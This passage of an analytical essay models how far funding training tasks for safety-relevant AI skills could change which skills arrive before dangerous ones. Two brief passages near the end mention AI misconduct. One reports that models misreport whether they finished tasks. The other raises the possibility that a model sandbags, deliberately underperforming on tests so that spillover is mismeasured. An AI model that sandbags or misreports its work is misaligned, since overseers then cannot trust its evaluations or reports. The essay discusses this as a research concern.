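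Developers may also ignore the released tasks, in which case the effect will be close to zero however good the tasks are. That result would be useful to the foundation, which needs to know what its money achieves, but it wouldn't show how much a model learns from training on them. To find that out, the foundation would need one developer to agree to use the tasks and another to go without them, and would then compare their progress on the two skills.

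Chance also makes the effect hard to measure. With 200 test tasks per skill, each score in the table has a standard error of about 3 points, and the final difference, which combines four scores, has a standard error of about 6 points. An effect of 12 points would be barely distinguishable from chance, even if we ignore that two skills never progress at exactly the same rate. Averaging over ten pairs of skills would cut the sampling error to about 2 points. But tests for twenty skills, at 200 tasks each and $1,000 a task, would cost $4 million, so a foundation with $10 million would have to fund far fewer training tasks in order to test whether they worked.

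## Estimating how far outside funding changes which skills arrive first

If a foundation spends $10 million on training tasks for a safety-relevant skill, models might learn that skill anywhere from less than a day to about a month earlier relative to the competing dangerous skill. That estimate multiplies four numbers, most of them assumptions. It is most sensitive to how soon the developer would have built similar tasks itself. Separating the four numbers also helps identify where people disagree about funding environments.

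### The formula

No published work gives a formula for this effect. A simple model multiplies the links between the grant and the skill:

gain in order = *p* × *f* × *D* × (1 − *k*)

Here *p* is the probability that a developer adopts the tasks, and *D* is the replacement delay in months. The developer gets the tasks *D* months early, but the skill may not arrive *D* months early, so *f* is the fraction of the delay that turns into earlier arrival. Spillover, *k*, is how many months earlier a competing skill arrives for each month gained on the target skill. For vulnerability patching, the competing skill is writing exploits. If *k* is 0.4, each month gained on patching also makes exploit writing arrive 0.4 months earlier, so defenders gain a net 0.6 months.

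At *k* = 1 the order doesn't change, and above 1 the funder has helped attackers more than defenders. Below 1 the target still gains, which is why Forethought says some spillover doesn't rule out a benefit. Leverage per dollar is the gain divided by the size of the grant, not counting the developer's spending on compute.

Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of adopting the tasks, half of a six-month delay turns into earlier arrival, and *k* is 0.4:

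0.3 × 0.5 × 6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54 months

That is about 16 days, averaged over two possible outcomes. There is a 70% chance that the developer ignores the tasks and nothing changes, and a 30% chance that the target skill arrives three months early and the competing skill 1.2 months early, for a net gain of 1.8 months.

| Case | *p* | *f* | *D* | *k* | Gain | Gain per $1 million of a $10 million grant |
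|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.54 months | 1.6 days |
| Developer close behind | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.09 months | 0.3 days |
| Favourable | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12 | 0.2 | 5.4 months | 16 days |

The tasks could be identical in the first two cases. Only the developer's plans differ, and the funder can't see those.

Even an expected gain of half a month could put patching ahead of exploit-writing, depending on how close together the two skills would otherwise have arrived. Suppose exploit-writing would otherwise have reached a dangerous level at any time from a year before useful patching to a year after it, with every date equally likely. A net gain of 1.8 months then reverses the order 7.5% of the time (1.8 ÷ 24). Since the developer adopts the tasks only 30% of the time, the overall chance is about 2%. In the favourable case it is 22%. Whether a 2% chance is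 worth $10 million depends on how much harm the better order would prevent. If the skills would have arrived three years apart, neither grant would change their order.

### From earlier tasks to an earlier skill

The value of *f* depends heavily on how close models are to being useful. Suppose a skill counts as arrived when models reach a certain score on a private test. General training raises the score by 1 point a month, practice on the funded tasks adds 14 points at once, and the developer would have had equally good tasks 12 months later.

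| Points short of the useful level | Arrival with funded tasks | Arrival without them | Months gained | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Month 0 | Month 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 14 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 20 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 24 | Month 10 | Month 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 30 | Month 16 | Month 16 | 0 | 0 |

With outside funding, a model that starts 30 points short of being useful does not become useful any sooner. It scores 14 points higher for a year, but that is not enough, and by the time it gets close the developer has its own tasks. If the model starts 10 points short, general training alone would have made it useful by month 10, so outside funding makes no difference to whether it is useful in the last two months of the replacement delay.

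In this case, the tasks are worth 14 months of ordinary progress, so the gain can't exceed 14 months even if the developer would never have built its own tasks. A long replacement delay therefore matters less than it seems to. If the delay *D* is 33 months, *f* can be at most 14/33, or about 0.42.

A funder should prefer skills that models have nearly mastered, because a lead on a distant skill may disappear before anyone can use it. Forethought also favours short-term accelerations, because the near future is easier to predict and AI methods will have changed less. A lead could last longer if the early skill speeds up further progress. For example, a model that can already patch software might help write harder patching tasks, and then even a skill 30 points short could arrive somewhat sooner.

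### Estimates for the example skills

Forethought guesses that outsiders could bring the most obviously profitable AI applications forward by only weeks or a few months. It thinks speedups of many months or even years may be possible for applications that have weaker incentives, are harder to envision or face other obstacles. The delays below fit that guess. They combine the earlier timelines for development with and without AI-generated environments, except for industrial control software, where 6 to 18 months is a new assumption. The values of *p*, *f* and *k* are also assumptions. Each cell gives a central value, with a range in brackets.

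| Skill | *p* | *f* | *D* (months) | *k* | Gain (months) | Gain if only *D* varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching common software | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 2 (0–6) | 0.7 (0.4–0.9) | 0.12 | 0–0.36 |
| Patching industrial control software | 0.25 (0.1–0.4) | 0.6 (0.3–0.8) | 12 (6–18) | 0.6 (0.2–1.0) | 0.72 | 0.36–1.08 |
| Running alignment experiments | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 1 (0–3) | 0.9 (0.6–1.1) | 0.02 | 0–0.07 |
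| Judgement specific to alignment research | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 10 (6–15) | 0.4 (0.2–0.7) | 0.54 | 0.32–0.81 |
| Forecasting | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 5 (1–15) | 0.2 (0.1–0.5) | 1.0 | 0.2–3.0 |
| Policy analysis | 0.2 (0.05–0.4) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 18 (9–33) | 0.2 (0.1–0.5) | 0.58 | 0.29–1.06 |

The adoption figures start from the earlier range of 6% to 66% for a donated set. Skills that developers already want get values near the top of that range.

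*f* depends mainly on how much the tasks would add to the developer's other training, which is why industrial control software gets a higher value than common software. Alignment judgement and policy analysis get low values because their graders are weak, so a model would learn less from each attempt.

The values of *k* have the least evidence behind them. For alignment research, the competing skill is AI research in general. The two overlap almost completely in running experiments, but less in judgement specific to alignment. Forecasting and policy analysis have no obvious competing skill. AI research stands in for one, because faster AI research leaves less time to prepare for everything else.

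Forecasting ranks first, but that result is fragile. Varying *p* or *f* across its range gives a forecasting gain of 0.6 to 1.4 months, varying *k* gives 0.6 to 1.1, and varying *D* gives 0.2 to 3. If cheap AI-written tasks lead developers to start on forecasting early, *D* is about 1 and forecasting falls behind policy analysis. Setting all four terms to their worst values gives 0.05 months and setting them all to their best gives 6.6, though either combination is unlikely.

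The figures for forecasting, industrial software, alignment judgement and policy analysis are therefore too close to rank. The low figures for common software and alignment experiments are more reliable, since several things would have to be wrong at once for either to be as high as the others.

Costs could change the comparison as well. Forecasting questions need dated records and little software, so $2 million might buy a set as good as the one assumed here, which would raise the gain from three days per $1 million to about 15. Repairing industrial software needs rare equipment and people who know it, so $10 million might not be enough. That is already twice the largest grant Open Philanthropy expected to make in its 2025 call on AI evaluations, which anticipated grants of $0.2 million to $5 million lasting six months to two years.

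A slow project can also reduce or eliminate the time a grant saves. The policy analysis figures assume that the funded set is ready in month 6. If the project takes two years and the developer's checks take two months, the set is ready in month 26. The developer would have had its own set between months 15 and 39, so the funded set would be ready at most 13 months earlier and could be ready 11 months later.

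### Why the terms can't vary freely

Multiplying the terms' central values doesn't work because the terms are not independent. Developers most readily adopt what they would soon have built anyway, so a high *p* tends to come with a low *D*.

Suppose a funder can't tell whether a developer is keen on a skill or indifferent to it, and thinks the two equally likely. A keen developer has an 80% chance of adopting the tasks but would have built its own a month later. An indifferent one has a 10% chance of adopting them and wouldn't have built any for 15 months. Multiplying *p* by *D* for each case gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 months for the keen developer and 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 months for the indifferent one, an average of 1.15 months. Multiplying the average *p* (0.45) by the average *D* (8 months) instead gives 3.6 months, which makes the grant look about three times as effective as it is, even before accounting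 for *f* and *k*.

Adoption is probably also correlated with spillover. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the tasks in an environment should resemble one another and draw on common skills. Developers have good reason to want this, since practice on one task then helps with the next. But practice at patching would also make a model better at attacks through those common skills. The tasks that developers like best may therefore have both a short replacement delay and a high *k*.

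A funder can avoid this problem by looking for skills that a developer wants but can't easily train. For example, a manufacturer of pump controllers might license its software to a university but not to an AI company, or former officials might write rubrics for a charity but not for a commercial data vendor. The developer might then gladly adopt tasks that it couldn't have made itself for another year or more.

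### Several developers

The formula treats the industry as one company. With several developers, the answer depends on whether one model with the skill is enough or every model needs it.

Suppose three developers would have their own patching tasks 2, 6 and 12 months after the funded set is ready, and each independently has a 30% chance of adopting that set. If defenders need just one good model, the gain depends on when the first developer has tasks. There is a 66% chance that at least one developer adopts the funded set, which would save two months, so the expected gain is 1.3 months. If the aim is for all widely used models to stop writing insecure code, the gain depends on when the last developer has tasks. The expected gain is then 2.2 months, though nothing is gained unless the slowest developer adopts the set. Both figures leave out *f* and *k*.

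Attackers also need only one model. If they can get a good exploit-writer soonest from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, spillover at that model's developer counts in full, even if the leading American companies control access to their own models. A single value of *k* doesn't capture this difference between developers.

### Displaced training and missing dates

Funded tasks take compute that the developer would have used for other training, so they delay the skills that training would have taught. If one of those skills is exploit-writing, the delay helps the funder and *k* should be lower. If patching tasks displace practice at detecting intrusions, defenders gain one skill earlier and another later. Two foundations that fund different protective skills at the same developer could slow each other down, and adding their separate estimates would then overstate their combined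 effect.

Some skills also have no clear arrival date. In policy analysis, for example, a model's memos get gradually better, and officials disagree about which ones are good. A funder can define arrival as reaching a particular test score, but as the example with the 14-point gain shows, choosing a different score can turn a gain of a year into no gain. The estimates for policy analysis and alignment judgement are therefore weaker than the others.

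A model's skill also protects no one until people use it. Forethought says that for some applications the main obstacle to adoption is outside the AI system, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust, and that protective capabilities have to come early enough for people to build other systems on top of them. A water company that updates its control software once a year may get no benefit from better patches that arrive two weeks sooner. For a skill like writing patches, paying to get the patches installed could help more than paying for training tasks.

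### Arguments for funding environments

Forethought makes the broadest case for speeding up helpful AI applications. It thinks perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already focus on this, and that the share could reasonably pass half once those applications matter more. The case depends mainly on *D*. AI is growing because investors and engineers haven't yet taken all the available opportunities, so it should be possible to speed up neglected applications somewhat. Forethought adds that anyone can speed up a helpful application without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one often requires broad agreement.

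This also supports other measures on Forethought's list, including better interfaces, trusted brands and persuading executives to reserve compute for protective research. The last could make an environment grant more valuable, because a developer that has already set compute aside is more likely to adopt the tasks and train on them heavily.

BlueDot starts from the evaluations AI companies publish with major model releases. By its reading, about half measure general abilities and the other half dangerous ones, so almost none measure whether models can help keep people safe. It wants beneficial capabilities to outpace dangerous ones "by a wide margin". It suggests finding good tasks by asking safety researchers to log, for a couple of weeks, every time an AI tool frustrates them or fails. This should help with *f*, because the tasks would then cover failures that delay real work.

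BlueDot is optimistic about *p* because it expects companies to pay for such tasks. It worries about *k*, so it warns against general abilities described in safety language. It says much less about *D*. If a company buys a hundred tasks and asks for more, the builders know that somebody will use them, but they should also suspect that the company would soon have wanted something similar anyway. A philanthropist gains more by funding a skill that the company would train on but wouldn't buy.

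Some people would give the environments away instead of selling them. In a 2025 online discussion, one participant pointed out that Nous Research, an open-model developer, had released the environments it used to train Hermes 4. The participant reasoned that if AI companies were collecting new environments, outsiders could have an impact by releasing free ones for moral reasoning or formal verification (mathematically proving that software does what it should). The participant compared this to adding text to language models' training data around 2020.

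The comparison overstates *p*. Adding a good document to training text takes a developer almost no work or compute, but using an environment means running it, checking its grader and generating many rollouts. A shared technical standard would remove some of that work. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced that a committee including Nvidia, Mercor, Reflection and Prime Intellect would coordinate OpenEnv, a common tool for creating environments. Its supporters include Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing. The announcement doesn't list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as committee members or supporters, so for now OpenEnv is better evidence about adoption by smaller developers.

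Prime Intellect supports open release for a different reason. It worries that open models will fall further behind if good environments stay expensive and closed. It also has a commercial interest in open release, since it sells training services to people outside the large companies. In the formula, its argument concerns which developers get the skill. Wider access is good if many defenders need a model they can run themselves, but for patching tasks with a high *k*, it also helps more developers improve at attacks.

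### Arguments against

*What's the deal with evals* challenges *D* most directly. It argues that anyone who wants a grant for an evaluation needs an especially strong case that AI companies wouldn't have created it by default, because otherwise the funder is doing the companies' work for them. It sums this up in a mock proverb, "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free". It also speculates that funders like evaluations partly because they get something concrete to point to, whereas a grant for theory or policy work may produce nothing visible.

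Both points apply at least as well to environments, which developers buy in far greater numbers than evaluations. A finished set of 5,000 tasks is easy to show to a board of trustees, but it is not evidence of whether the developer would have had the same tasks in March anyway.

A harsher complaint is that the work does harm. In an online argument about whether AI safety needs more founders, one participant predicted that encouraging young people to start organisations would mostly produce vaguely "safety-adjacent" environments for sale to the big AI companies, and guessed that these make things worse. The participant wasn't confident and was curious about environments that train models to monitor other models, but expected most of the rest to end up as generic training data. The participant's example was an environment for navigating Wikipedia, which its makers present as a safety measure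 because it reduces false statements but which the participant thought simply makes the model more capable.

This is a claim that *k* is close to or above 1. It is hard to reconcile with the complaint that funders merely supply what developers would have built. If *D* is zero, the grant wastes money and saves the developer some, but it barely changes which skills a model has at any given time. Serious harm requires both a long replacement delay and high spillover. Another participant in the same argument made the related point that so many people are already trying to make AI more capable that a small startup would struggle to make things much worse.

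A third participant replied that safety-adjacent environments are still net positive, though a poor use of time for people who understand AI risk deeply. The participant argued that today's models often write insecure code and misreport whether they finished a task, so catching one doing so reveals little about its intentions. If training made such lapses rare, each one would be a much stronger warning, and developers could set their automatic monitors to react to smaller signs of trouble. The participant also suspected that reducing flattery and false claims helps alignment research more than it helps other AI research, because alignment research relies more on work that is hard to check.

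The suspicion about alignment research is a testable claim that *k* is low for honesty. The formula doesn't include the benefit of clearer warnings, since that benefit would be real even if no skill arrived earlier than another. The participant thought the main drawback was making AI companies look safer than they are and preventing some of the minor accidents that might alarm the public, but expected this effect to be small because companies already build the environments that help their image most.

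The deepest objection is to measuring the order of skills at all. *A note about differential technological development*, a post and discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes alignment work that many people can do at once from work that has to proceed one step after another. It argues that the step-by-step work is the bottleneck because more researchers or AI assistants can't shorten it much. On this view, that work needs time before advanced AI arrives, and the benefits of extra parallel work don't justify using up that time. The discussion therefore harshly criticizes people who advance AI capabilities at large companies on the grounds that they are also helping with alignment.

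The formula can include this objection with one more term:

*p* × *f* × *D* × (1 − *k* − *w* × *a*)

Here *a* is how many months sooner advanced AI in general arrives for each month the target skill gains. The weight *w* is how many months of better order the funder would give up to avoid one month of general acceleration. Suppose *a* is 0.02, or about 15 hours per month. With *w* = 5, the extra term is 0.1. That cancels the benefit of training models to run alignment experiments, where *k* was 0.9, but only reduces the factor for forecasting from 0.8 to 0.7. Somebody who thinks the step-by-step work is nearly all that matters might set *w* at 50, in which case even the forecasting grant does harm. If developers mostly move effort between projects of similar value, *a* could be close to zero, and the weight would hardly matter.

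### Measuring spillover before paying for tasks

Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, Tinker. One project it proposes is to fine-tune a model on defensive skills and then measure how much both defence and offence improve. The company suggests that sorting reports of flaws, detecting attacks and hardening systems may help defenders more than attackers, while exploiting flaws and evading detection favour attackers.

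Thinking Machines treats the existence of such a gap as an open question and gives two reasons a low measured *k* could be wrong. Training might have suppressed the offensive skill without removing it, so an attacker could restore it with some further fine-tuning. Or the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse when tested. A careful experiment would therefore include an attempt to recover the offensive skill before reporting *k*.

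For a foundation considering $10 million of tasks on industrial control software, $50,000 is 0.5% of the budget. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0. With the table's other central values, the grant is worth 1.44 months in the first case and nothing in the second, which averages to the table's 0.72 months. A reliable experiment would show which case applies, and in the second the foundation could move almost all of the $10 million to a different skill. The result from an open model might not carry over exactly to a frontier developer's larger one, so the foundation would still want to repeat the test on the first batch of tasks before ordering the rest.
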